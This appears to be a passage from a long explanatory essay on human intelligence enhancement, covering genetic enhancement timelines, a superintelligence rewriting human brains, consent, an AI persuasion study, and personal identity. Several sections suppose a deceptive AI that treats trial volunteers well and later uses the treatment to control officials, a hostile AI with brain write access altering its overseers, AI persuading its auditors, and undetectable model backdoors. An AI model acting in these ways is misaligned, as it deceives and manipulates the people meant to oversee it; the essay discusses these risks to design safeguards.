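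Even the prospect of enhanced rivals could do harm. AI companies might hurry to build a superintelligence before cleverer people could overtake or stop them. A government might do the same if another country was enhancing its citizens and refused to share the method. Enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up, which would give their rivals ample time to react and perhaps enough to build a superintelligence.

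Benson-Tilsen also considers whether enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. One commenter tried to test the idea by estimating the number of people with very high IQs. If IQ worldwide followed the standard curve, about 11 million people would score above 145, yet almost none of them work on the dangers of AI. Others argued that the true number was lower, but the point would hold even if it were one million. The comparison suggests that intelligence alone won't lead people to work on these dangers, though it doesn't show that intelligence is useless for making AI safe, since many of these people chose their careers before the dangers were widely known.

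Benson-Tilsen often answers such objections by saying that more intelligence might help solve the problems they raise, including the hard problem of changing society if it steers clever people into dangerous research. But the same answer could be given to any drawback of enhancement, so it can't show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

### The value of arriving late

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years, but he thinks people should not be confident that it will come that soon. He also points out that a pause in AI development is valuable only if someone uses the time to prepare a lasting solution. If enhancement is that solution, having it a year earlier is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

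He supports this with a calculation. Suppose there is a constant chance h each year that someone builds a lethal AGI, and that enhanced people would end the danger when they were ready. If extra funding made them ready in 40 years instead of 50, the chance of survival would rise by

gain = (1 − h)⁴⁰ − (1 − h)⁵⁰

With a yearly risk of 5 per cent, the gain is about 5 percentage points. At 10 per cent it is about 1 point, which would still be a large benefit if human survival is at stake. At 20 per cent it is about one hundredth of a point, and at 50 per cent, which is closer to what the shortest forecasts imply, it is practically zero.

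Someone who thinks AGI is probably close could still get a useful result by allowing for the chance that they are wrong. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 50 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that it is 2 per cent. The gain is about 0.8 points, nearly all of it from the 2 per cent case. A lasting halt would have a similar effect, because it would lower the yearly risk.

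The formula also assumes that enhancement is certain to work, that extra money would save ten years and that enhanced people would not increase the danger in the meantime. If enhanced people had only a one in ten chance of ending the danger, the 5-point gain would fall to half a point. If they sped up Blue research, the gain could become a loss.

Critics of *New cause area* would rather solve alignment first and then use a safe superintelligence to develop enhancement, which would be quicker. They also share Vinge's doubt that enhanced humans would reliably mean well. Benson-Tilsen replies that after about ten years of alignment research, much of it at MIRI, he concluded that more money for the field currently does almost no good. He thinks additional money should go toward a global ban on AGI research or toward enhancement. He calls this view controversial, and many alignment researchers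 would disagree with it.

Their disagreement is about what alignment research lacks. Longer timelines would give enhanced children a chance to contribute, but they would not let people keep pace with AI, which could outrun them as easily in 2060 as in 2030. Even with longer timelines, enhancement would not help alignment if the main shortage is of something other than intelligence. If researchers mainly lack time, a halt would help them without any change to their genes. If they lack experience with systems that resemble a superintelligence, brilliant people working during a halt would lack it too.

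McAleese suggests cheaper ways to get some of the same benefits now. Researchers could turn vague safety questions into concrete tests, which would let them make progress by trial and error. They could also divide hard problems into parts that many moderately talented people could work on. Benson-Tilsen doubts that alignment can be divided so neatly.

The same question affects which kind of enhancement is worth funding. A commenter on *New cause area* claimed that the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that campaigns against lead paint, can raise children's IQ for less than a dollar per point. Benson-Tilsen welcomed the work but replied that humanity particularly needs more people of extraordinary ability, and that the gain from removing lead can't be repeated. If alignment and the regulation of AI depend more on having many competent people than on having more extraordinary ones,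 removing lead would be the better investment, although those children would also need about twenty years to grow up.

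## Could a superintelligence do the modifying, and could people trust it?

If nobody can enhance people before a superintelligence arrives, the superintelligence might do it afterwards. But people wouldn't be able to follow its thinking, and they would have to agree to let it modify their minds before they had the understanding that the changes were meant to give them.

### Who has proposed this?

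Very few people have explicitly proposed that a superior intelligence change people so that they can share its understanding. Vinge's wish to become a machine god and the Edge contributor's mention of a hybrid superintelligence were both passing remarks. Writers on enhancement usually imagine people changing themselves or their children. *Intelligence Amplification* is an index of posts from 2009 to 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. It includes titles on gene editing, "superbabies" and photographic memory, but none about having an AI make the changes.

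The most searching early treatment is a story, Lem's (1973) *Golem's Inaugural Lecture—About Man Threefold*, in which a supercomputer called Golem XIV tells human listeners what lies ahead of them. In the version printed in *Imaginary Magnitude*, Golem expects people to master the genetic code and use it to build far more than living things, until they need knowledge that no human mind can hold. A higher intelligence could then give them results, but "only the fruits—not the knowledge itself". They would become its wards, like children who never grow up. If they refused, they would have to stop being natural humans. Golem thinks merely improving the brain would not be enough, because evolution has already brought it close to the limit of what its materials allow.

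Golem never offers to operate on its listeners and says that urging them to remake themselves "would be ridiculous". Lem later wrote of the book that he had never advocated abandoning the human being and that nobody could seriously express such a view. The lecture describes a dilemma, and modification by AI would be an attempt to escape it by letting the wards grow up.

Golem also claims that only a higher mind can see where a lower one's limits lie, but people may be able to discover that they have a limit even if they can't tell what lies beyond it. A traveller on a globe can circle it for ever without meeting an edge, while someone outside sees at once that it is finite. But a surveyor on the ground could draw a triangle from the North Pole to two points on the equator, a quarter of the way round the world from each other. Its angles would add up to 270 degrees instead of 180, so she would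 know that her world was curved. Gödel and Turing similarly used human reasoning to find limits on what reasoning can do.

Bostrom came closer to proposing this in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he wrote that a superintelligence could give people opportunities to "vastly increase our own intellectual and emotional capabilities". In *Superintelligence* (2009), he listed human enhancement and uploading among the technologies a superintelligence could develop quickly, along with weapons of all kinds. He also expected it to be "super-effective" at persuading and manipulating people. His book *Deep Utopia* (2024), about what people would do once machines could do everything for them, considers a student who is spared years of study because a machine edits her brain.

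In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman suggests that AI could speed up science so much that "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces" might come a year after a major breakthrough in materials science. In his account, AI helps people invent these interfaces, and people choose whether to use them.

In 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky wrote a series of essays on what he called Fun Theory, which asks what would make life worth living once technology had removed most hardships. He argued that people who tried to upgrade their own brains would risk going insane, because each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are. A slight imbalance in the brain's chemistry may be enough to cause psychosis. He thought a well-designed AI could change one part while adjusting everything that depended on it, and could find a series of gradual changes that kept the person sane.

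But Yudkowsky did not want the AI to do everything for people. He criticised the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where vastly superior machines called Minds run everything and humans live for about four hundred years without getting any wiser. He would rather have people grow into such minds themselves, at a pace that was good for them, with help from an AI that was not itself a person. His essay *Free to Optimize* mentions a claim that animals would rather reward themselves than receive the same reward from a caretaker, though he wasn't sure the finding was real. One reader objected that some people would want to rush ahead and would soon dominate the rest. Yudkowsky suggested that time could run at different speeds for different people, which presumably requires everyone to live in a simulation.

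### What could it do that people can't?

A superintelligence would be most useful for predicting how changes interact. Suppose a plan for someone's brain involves 1,000 changes. They form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and any of these combinations could be harmful even if each change was safe alone. Biologists could never test them all on people. An AI with an accurate model of the brain could search for the dangerous ones before doctors treated anyone.

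To rewire an adult's brain, the AI would also need to know how that particular brain stores knowledge. It might infer this from brain recordings, which would solve the data format problem that makes it hard to write beliefs into a brain. It would then need a way to reach billions of cells without damaging them. Bostrom's list of possible technologies includes medical nanotechnology, which might mean tiny machines that travel through the brain, but nobody has built anything close to that.

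Known physics doesn't seem to forbid any of this. Learning already changes an adult brain's connections, and evolution turned an ape's brain into one that can do algebra. But even if the original brain and the modified one are both physically possible, a person might not survive the change from one to the other. Nobody has shown that an existing adult could be gradually changed into a mind that grasps a superintelligence's concepts while remaining sane at every stage.

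Intelligence also can't replace missing data. Even a superintelligence would have to measure a patient's brain to learn what was in it, and wait for some long-term effects to appear. The prospect of a superintelligence solving the problem is a reason not to rule the idea out, but it isn't a basis for predicting what the treatment would be, how long it would take or how often it would fail.

### Moving a mind into a computer

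Whole brain emulation would run a mind on a computer, where it would be easier to edit. As Bostrom describes it, technicians would cut a brain into slices and scan them, and software would turn the images into a three-dimensional map of the neurons and their connections. Programmers would add models of how each basic element behaves, then run the whole brain on a powerful enough computer. The emulation would also need a real or simulated body so it could see and act. Slicing destroys the original brain, and philosophers disagree about whether the emulation would be the same person.

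The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how much of its detail must be reproduced. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a network of simplified firing neurons would need about 10¹⁸ operations per second to run at human speed. Supercomputers reached that level in 2022. If the emulation also had to reproduce the electrical behaviour of each part of every neuron, it would need about 10²², which is 10,000 times as many. Including the cells' chemistry would raise the figure to about 10²⁵.

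In 2024, a large consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple simulation that predicted which neurons would respond to sugar and start the fly feeding. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a similar model to a simulated fly's body, which could walk and groom itself. However, the engineers had decided how a few of the brain's output neurons would control ready-made movements, so the demonstration did not show that the map alone could produce a fly's behaviour.

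A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a scan of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue that took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a scan of a whole brain would take up about 1.7 billion terabytes. Even a complete map might not be enough to emulate a brain. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, and nobody has yet built an emulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The map shows which neurons connect, but gives only a rough idea of how strongly they affect one another, and it leaves out the chemical signals that spread between them.

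An emulation would also start with the same concepts as the original person, however fast it ran. But because it is software, the AI could edit it without surgery, try each change on a copy and discard the failures.

Using that advantage may be morally unacceptable. If the emulation is conscious, each copy may be conscious too, and a change that drives a copy mad would make someone suffer. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict the effects of a change without simulating the person in enough detail to create another person, but nobody knows how much detail that is.

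### Giving an AI write access to the brain

Some patients already let software change their brain activity. One device for epilepsy detects the start of a seizure and sends a pulse to interrupt it, and newer implants for Parkinson's disease adjust their stimulation in response to the patient's brain activity. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026) predicts that AI systems that both read from and write to the brain will be among the technology's most transformative uses within ten years, for example in restoring speech and treating disorders that drugs can't control. Doctors can make such devices fairly safe by limiting where they stimulate and how strongly. An AI that rewrote someone's concepts would need much wider access, and a doctor could not set a simple limit that let in helpful ideas but kept out harmful ones.

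Shulman objected to brain interfaces as a way of making AI safe. He wrote that people should not give an advanced AI read and write access to their brains if they don't trust it, and that they don't need the interface if the AI is trying to help them, because it will understand their ordinary speech very well. He thought the bottleneck was the speed of human thought.

This is a strong argument against using implants to align an AI. Write access would let a hostile system change the people who were supposed to control it, and a person whose judgement it had altered might not notice. But Shulman's point about speech concerns people explaining themselves to the AI. A trustworthy AI might still have something to tell them that they couldn't follow in any words. Golem compares speaking to humans with giving birth to a leviathan through the eye of a needle, which works only if the leviathan shrinks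 to the size of a flea. Write access could be useful in that case, but people would need good reason to trust the AI before giving it that access.

In his Fun Theory essays, Yudkowsky imagined an AI with a clean, modular design that could upgrade itself a billion times, with a guarantee that each step was correct. Today's leading systems learn from data, and nobody fully understands how they work. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that improving one part can make the whole system worse, so even a guarantee would have to cover the right thing. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* wrote that nobody knows how to make an AI or a person more intelligent while preserving what they care about. An AI that drifted from its makers' goals while upgrading itself would be a poor choice to supervise anyone else's upgrades.

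### The circle in consent

A patient can consent to a hip replacement without understanding the surgery. She knows what pain and walking feel like and roughly how often the operation goes wrong, and she can ask people who have had it. She judges the result by standards the operation won't change.

Modification by a superintelligence is harder to judge if its main purpose is to give someone concepts she can't currently form. She may need to understand the concepts to decide whether they are worth having, but she can understand them only after the change. She could ask the AI, but its explanation would have to leave out whatever she can't yet understand. She could wait and decide afterwards whether she was glad, but the AI would have shaped the mind that made that judgement. Her approval would be weak evidence that the change was good, because a change that simply made people love being changed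 would get the same approval.

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a milder version of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that people can't know in advance what it will be like to become a parent, and that becoming one may change what they want. People still choose to have children, and few would say they can't choose freely. But a prospective parent can observe many people who already have children, and no superintelligence designs the change or has an interest in her decision.

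People can partly avoid this circularity by judging the new abilities by their results. A volunteer who claimed to understand a new theory could use it to predict an experiment's result, find a mistake in someone else's work or teach a simpler part of the theory to an unmodified colleague. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess showed what they had learned by solving new puzzles. These tests could confirm that a volunteer had gained a real ability, but not that the AI had changed nothing else about them.

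Such tests matter because people can feel that they understand something when they don't. The American psychologist William James wrote in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902) that people who inhale nitrous oxide seem to see profound truths, but that these vanish as they come round, and any words they remember turn out to be nonsense. It might be much easier for an AI to produce that feeling than to make someone understand a difficult concept. Volunteers given only the feeling could sincerely report that the treatment had worked.

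James's example also shows the weakness of a trial period. Suppose the AI changed someone for a week and then restored her brain. She might remember that the new understanding had seemed wonderful without remembering what it was. She would then have to decide whether to be changed again based on a memory she could no longer check.

### Would people's agreement be free?

Even an excellent explanation would be suspect if the AI could get people to agree to almost anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

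In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, then discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. They rated the proposal again after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The most successful persuaders could win up to £1,000.

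| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, compared with the unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

No human persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance could explain. Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The gap between them and the AI narrowed, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

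The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI to human speed and limited the length of its messages, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and groups of persuaders that made more claims generally changed more minds.

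Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up, with a correlation of only 0.05. This is the most troubling result for consent. Being persuaded by good evidence doesn't make a decision less free, but people should be able to say no when the evidence is false, and these participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones.

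In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the unrelated chat, talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, while talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. So the AI's advantage extended beyond questionnaire answers to actual donations, though giving away a few pence is a much smaller decision than agreeing to brain surgery.

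The effects also faded. At a follow-up in September 2026, the AI's effect on participants' political views had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. A compulsory waiting period could therefore protect people from agreeing to a change because of one impressive conversation. It would do less to protect someone who talked to the AI every day, a situation the study did not test. It would also be useless after the change if the AI had altered the person's brain to make her agree.

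The participants were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, and people might resist much harder if the subject were their own minds. But the AIs were ordinary commercial systems, and a superintelligence might be far more persuasive. If it could read people's brains, it might also tailor its arguments to each person, although *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that studies disagree about how much this adds. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI could persuade the people who audit it, which weakens any plan that relies on experts to approve its work.

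### Small steps, volunteers and outside checks

The most obvious precaution, making small changes and reversing any that go wrong, would catch sudden failures. But if each step had a 1 per cent chance of causing harm that nobody noticed, 100 steps would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one such harm. Comparing each version of a person with the previous one could also miss gradual changes. A trait that grew by 1 per cent at each step would double after 70 steps, though no single step looked alarming. Examiners should therefore compare each version with a detailed record made before the first change.

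Changes to a living brain are hard to reverse because the brain keeps learning while they are in place. Removing a million new connections would not remove the habits and memories that formed around them. An emulation could return to a saved copy, but that would erase everything the person had experienced since. A modified person might also refuse to go back. She could agree in advance to let others reverse the change over her objections, but they would then be overruling someone who might understand more than they did.

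Testing the method on volunteers first would reveal common problems. If 300 volunteers were unharmed, researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of harm was below 1 per cent. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 unharmed volunteers. These figures cover only harms that appear during the trial, and Yudkowsky warned that some kinds of madness might take time to develop.

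A trial also assumes that the treatment will work the same way later, which is reasonable for a drug but not for an AI that knows it is being tested. A deceptive AI would have good reason to treat the first 30,000 people perfectly and use the treatment to control officials only after enough of them had accepted it.

Governments could separate the design from the operation. The AI would submit a complete written plan, independent experts and other AI systems would examine it, and machines without any connection to the AI would carry it out. The AI could not then change the plan after seeing how the volunteer responded. Governments could also require the AI to predict, in plain language, what each volunteer would be able to do afterward and what would stay the same. Unmodified people could check those predictions, and a system that was repeatedly wrong would lose its permission to design modifications.

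The plan itself would be much harder to inspect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains an AI system can hide a trigger in it that changes its decisions, and that no efficient test of the system's behaviour can reveal the trigger. For some kinds of system, even inspecting all the internal numbers would not help. Checkers who can see every connection in a network may therefore still be unable to rule out sabotage. The proof is about software, though, and biological neurons may be too noisy for the same trick.

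An independent second AI could check the plan, but people would need a reason to trust that AI too. The easiest way to get one would be to observe it over a long period on tasks where people can tell whether its answers are right. Its record on those tasks would be weaker evidence of how well it checks plans that no unmodified person could judge.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky suggested a standard for cases where people can't judge for themselves. He proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would predict how people's wishes would develop under these conditions and act where the wishes agreed. It would hold back where they conflicted or the prediction was too uncertain.

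To decide whether to modify someone, the AI would predict whether a better-informed version of that person would want the change. This is more respectful than considering only what would make her happy, and it resembles how families decide for a relative in a coma by asking what he would have chosen. But the family has known the relative for years, while the AI would be predicting the wishes of someone who has never existed.

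Consent then becomes circular again, because an unmodified person can't check what her more intelligent self would want, any more than she can check the concepts that self would have. The answer may also depend on how the AI extrapolates her values. Someone who heard the case for bodily integrity before the case for enhancement might settle on different values from someone who heard them in the opposite order, and both might be consistent, so whoever chose the order would influence the answer. If the AI had to simulate the wiser self in detail to find out what she thought, it might also create her in the process, without asking anyone.

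Yudkowsky himself later described the idea as too complicated for the first advanced AI, and thought that such a system should have a limited task instead. An AI that could reliably work out humanity's deeper wishes, and would act on them, would already be aligned, so the standard can't establish that the AI is safe.

The AI's prediction of whether a person would approve of a change if she knew more could still be useful as an additional veto. The change would need both her actual consent and a prediction that she would approve. The AI could then block something she had agreed to, for instance if it expected her to be horrified once she understood the consequences. A mistaken or dishonest prediction could deny her a change that would have been good for her, but it could not impose one she had refused. The AI could still talk her into agreeing, so she would also need the waiting period and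 some limit on how much it could say.

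## Would the modified person be the same person, with the same values?

Suppose a woman freely agreed to be modified, the treatment worked, and the person who woke up could follow a superintelligence's reasoning. If that person was someone else, the woman who agreed would have died without gaining this ability, and a cleverer successor would have taken her place. Even if she survived, she might no longer care about the things she had wanted the ability for.

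### Three accounts of survival

A person can be exactly like someone else without being that person. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his essay "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", the philosopher David Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Something other than likeness must therefore make a later person the same as an earlier one, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

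Imagine that Ruth, a judge, has her reasoning enhanced in ten yearly steps. Each step keeps 80 per cent of the memories, habits of thought and aims she had just before it and replaces the rest. If each step is as likely to replace original material as material added by earlier steps, the share of her original mind left after n steps is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 per cent after three steps, 33 per cent after five and 11 per cent after ten. Nobody can count the contents of a mind, but the numbers make the disagreement easier to see.

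On the bodily account, a person survives as long as her living brain or body does. Its matter can change, since the body constantly replaces its own molecules, but the organism has to stay alive. If surgeons rewire Ruth's neurons and keep them alive, she survives all ten steps. If they replace the neurons with chips, she dies at some point, though nobody could say at which chip. A person can survive in this sense and still lose much of her memory and personality, as people with advanced dementia do.

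On the psychological account, a person's survival depends on their mind. John Locke based this account on memory. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 with a story that the philosopher Susan Schneider retells in *Future Minds* (2008). A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory makes someone the same person, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, so the boy must be the general. But the general doesn't remember being flogged, so by the same rule he isn't the boy, which is a contradiction.

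The usual repair is to count overlapping chains of memories, habits and intentions. Ruth then survives, because each version of her overlaps heavily with the one before. But if surgeons made all the changes in one operation, there would be no intermediate versions. The woman who woke up would share only 11 per cent of Ruth's mind, and on this account Ruth would probably be dead. Her survival would depend on the pace of the treatment, even though the resulting mind would be the same. Schneider objects that the account has no rule for how big a break is too big. Erasing a few bad chess habits seems harmless and erasing a childhood seems fatal, and she suspects that the changes needed to reach superintelligence would include unclear cases between the two.

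Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should care about psychological connections, such as shared memories and character, rather than identity. These connections can hold to a greater or lesser degree. To show that identity is not what matters, he imagined surgeons dividing a man's brain and putting each half into a new body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, because they are two different people, and neither has a better claim than the other, so he has not survived as either. Yet it would be strange for him to fear this as he fears death, because each of the two preserves everything he could want from survival.

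In his view, once Ruth knows how much of her mind each step would keep and how each version leads to the next, there is no deeper fact about whether the tenth version would really be her. She could reasonably care less about the tenth version than about the second, but more than about a stranger.

Philosophers disagree widely about personal identity. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which also asked about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter. The "further-fact" view in the table is that identity consists in something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul.

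| View of personal identity | Share who accepted or leaned towards it | Of these, called the machine survival | Called it death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | | 38% | 31% |

Parfit's view makes the fear of not surviving enhancement seem confused, but *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that it also removes the usual motive for enhancement. People who hope to become posthuman, with abilities far beyond any human's, want to enjoy those abilities themselves, and this desire makes sense only if survival matters in the ordinary way. But they believe the change is possible because they think a person is only a pattern, and that belief goes with the view that survival does not matter in that way.

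Ruth could accept the second view and still want someone closely connected to her to understand. She would then need a reason to care about the connection, because if she only wanted the understanding to exist, the superintelligence's understanding would be enough. Similarly, Schneider argues that people who think there is no self might still enhance themselves to add intelligence to the universe, but that building a machine would do that too.

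### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Chalmers thinks a person could survive having their whole biological brain replaced, if it happened gradually. He imagines engineers replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job, until no neurons are left after 100 months.

Consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade or stay throughout. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have to end a full inner life, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, Dave would at some point have only a fraction of his former experience, perhaps seeing in black and white. But his circuits would still do everything his neurons had done, so he would go on describing colours and sincerely believe nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that someone who reasons normally could be so wrong about his own experience. He concludes that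 consciousness would most likely stay.

Some people do make mistakes of this kind. A few patients who go blind after damage to the visual part of the brain insist they can see. But they walk into furniture and invent explanations for it, so their reasoning or their access to information is clearly impaired. Dave would have neither impairment, so these cases weaken Chalmers's argument but do not refute it.

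Chalmers argues next that Dave himself survives. Replacing 1 per cent of a brain doesn't seem to kill anyone, and if Dave is the same person after each month as he was before it, he is the same person after 100 months. Chalmers thinks the case is stronger still if Dave was awake throughout, with an unbroken stream of consciousness. He is much less sure that a person would survive if their brain were scanned and destroyed and the copy run on a computer, and says he would hesitate to do it.

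Schneider doubts both conclusions. In her book *Artificial You*, excerpted in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), she warns that if silicon can't support consciousness, someone who replaced the relevant parts of her brain with chips would become a "zombie", behaving as before but experiencing nothing. Even if chips can be conscious, too many changes might leave a different person. She uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to argue that copying someone's pattern isn't enough to preserve the person. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to move his mind into an android, but after the scan he is still in his old body and still dying. The android has his pattern and believes it is Jake, but it can't be, because the original Jake still exists and two people can't both be him.

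In her earlier paper, Schneider used almost the same example as Chalmers, in which doctors replace 1 per cent of a patient's neurons at each visit, but she drew the opposite conclusion. She compared the finished silicon brain to a copy assembled on another planet, which would clearly be someone else. Since no single visit could turn the patient into a copy, she concluded that something was deeply wrong with the idea that a person is a pattern.

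The example doesn't show which of them is right, because one can reason through the small steps equally well forwards from the first month, where Chalmers is confident, or backwards from the last visit, where Schneider is. Schneider's comparison also leaves out a difference that she later stressed. In the Nautilus excerpt, she suggests that a person may need a continuous path through space and time as well as a pattern. A brain replaced inside its own skull has such a path, unlike a copy on another planet.

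Chalmers and Schneider differ most clearly over the premise that consciousness depends only on how a system's parts affect one another, not on what they are made of. Chalmers accepts it. He grants that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that nobody knows how neurons could be either. Schneider doesn't claim that the premise is false. She told the journalist John Horgan, in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, that she suspects scientists will eventually find out whether chips can support consciousness, and she has proposed two tests. If chips can't, she said, consciousness may limit how far people can enhance themselves.

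Schneider and Chalmers differ less sharply on survival. Schneider thinks the self may depend on a working brain, so replacing too much of it could kill the person. She calls this effect "brain drain". Chalmers leans towards the psychological account but isn't sure of it. Schneider says she would gladly accept many enhancements if she knew she would still be herself. To be safe, she would stick to slow, biological ones, though she might risk some chips if she had a month to live.

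Neither of them should reassure Ruth much. In Chalmers's example, each new part does exactly what the old one did, so Dave thinks and acts as he would have anyway, whereas enhancement is supposed to make Ruth think differently. Chalmers argues that Dave's experience would not fade because it would be odd for Dave not to notice. But Ruth would expect her experience to change, and might mistake a real loss for part of the treatment. Chalmers also considers a mind rebuilt one part at a time until it has "a wholly different cognitive architecture". He thinks it reasonable to say that the person survives if each stage is psychologically continuous with the last, but offers no further argument.

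Another approach is to count the machine as part of the person. Chalmers and Andy Clark have argued that a mind can extend beyond the skull, for example into a notebook that someone relies on to remember things. Checketts (2023) reports that a group of ethicists used this idea to answer the worry that AI-driven brain implants threaten a patient's identity. He objects that this answer dismisses the danger of irreversible harm to a person's sense of self. Counting an implant as part of a person also doesn't ensure that the person understands its answers. Ruth might count an implant as hers, as she does her diary, but if it did the reasoning and gave her only the result, she would be in the same position as the owner of Lem's amplifier.

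### What Agar thinks people would lose

The philosopher Nicholas Agar objects to radical enhancement even for people who would survive it. According to *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021), he accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", but rejects improvements far beyond this. In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argues that the value of an experience depends on the species of whoever has it, and that this gives people a strong reason to remain human.

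In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014), part of a public exchange with John Danaher, Agar wrote that many of the things people value most depend on human abilities. For example, readers love Jane Austen for what she tells them about human beings, and husbands and wives care about the distinctively human ways they relate to each other. He sees nothing inferior about being posthuman or a chimpanzee, but thinks that, given his own values, becoming either would be a mistake for him.

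In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar applies the idea to chess. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could evaluate 200 million positions a second. A player with that ability on a chip in his brain would win more games but miss the experience of slowly becoming good at chess. A review of the book argues that people brilliant enough to be bored by today's problems would find harder ones. That answers the worry about boredom but not Agar's main worry, which is about attachment. For example, someone who loves her husband doesn't want a guarantee that she will later find somebody more interesting.

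Danaher suggested that a gradual change, with each stage closely linked to the one before, might preserve identity. Agar answered that dementia is gradual too, and people still want to prevent it. He is right that a bad change is still bad when it happens gradually. But dementia destroys abilities, so the comparison doesn't show that gaining abilities is bad.

### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

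In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people alive today. He sets aside cost, danger and the effects on society.

To support the first claim, Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A man climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and the sea stretching to the horizon. Before exploring any of it, the tribe could reasonably expect so much land to hold something valuable. Bostrom thinks the range of posthuman lives is similarly vast compared with the range of human ones. This is a reason to expect that some posthuman lives would be good, but not that a person could reach one and keep what she already has.

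Bostrom recognises that the second claim needs more argument. Joseph Haydn may have had a better life than the ordinary Joe Bloggs, but turning Bloggs into Haydn would wipe out everything that made him Bloggs. Bostrom thinks a person could survive becoming posthuman. He argues that the case for survival is strongest when the change adds abilities without removing old ones and happens slowly, in steps that the person chooses freely and competently. She should still be able to use her old abilities from time to time, and should keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships. The change should also fit the story she tells about her life.

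Ruth's treatment fails to meet several of these conditions because it replaces a fifth of her mind at every step. Bostrom says survival doesn't require all of them, but his argument best supports an enhancement that leaves most of the original mind in place. It is unclear whether such an enhancement could give anyone a superintelligence's concepts.

Bostrom's own description of the early stages of enhancement shows how hard it might be to keep everything from one's earlier life. The newly enhanced person feels deeper affection for those she loves, but she stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with her old friends, and finds new friends for more serious conversation. Bostrom presents this as an improvement, but Agar, and perhaps the old friends, could see it as a loss.

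Bostrom accepts that some people have commitments that rule out becoming posthuman. If Mr Bloggs has promised never to go against his wife's deepest wishes, and she deeply wishes him not to become posthuman, the change could be bad for him even if it made him healthier and wiser. Bostrom thinks such cases are unusual, and that most people could keep their promises better with greater abilities. This is plausible for a promise to finish a book or pay a debt, but less so for a promise to grow old with someone.

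### Choosing a life one can't yet judge

Ruth might try to settle the matter by comparing the two lives. The standard method is to list the possible outcomes of each choice, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and add up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

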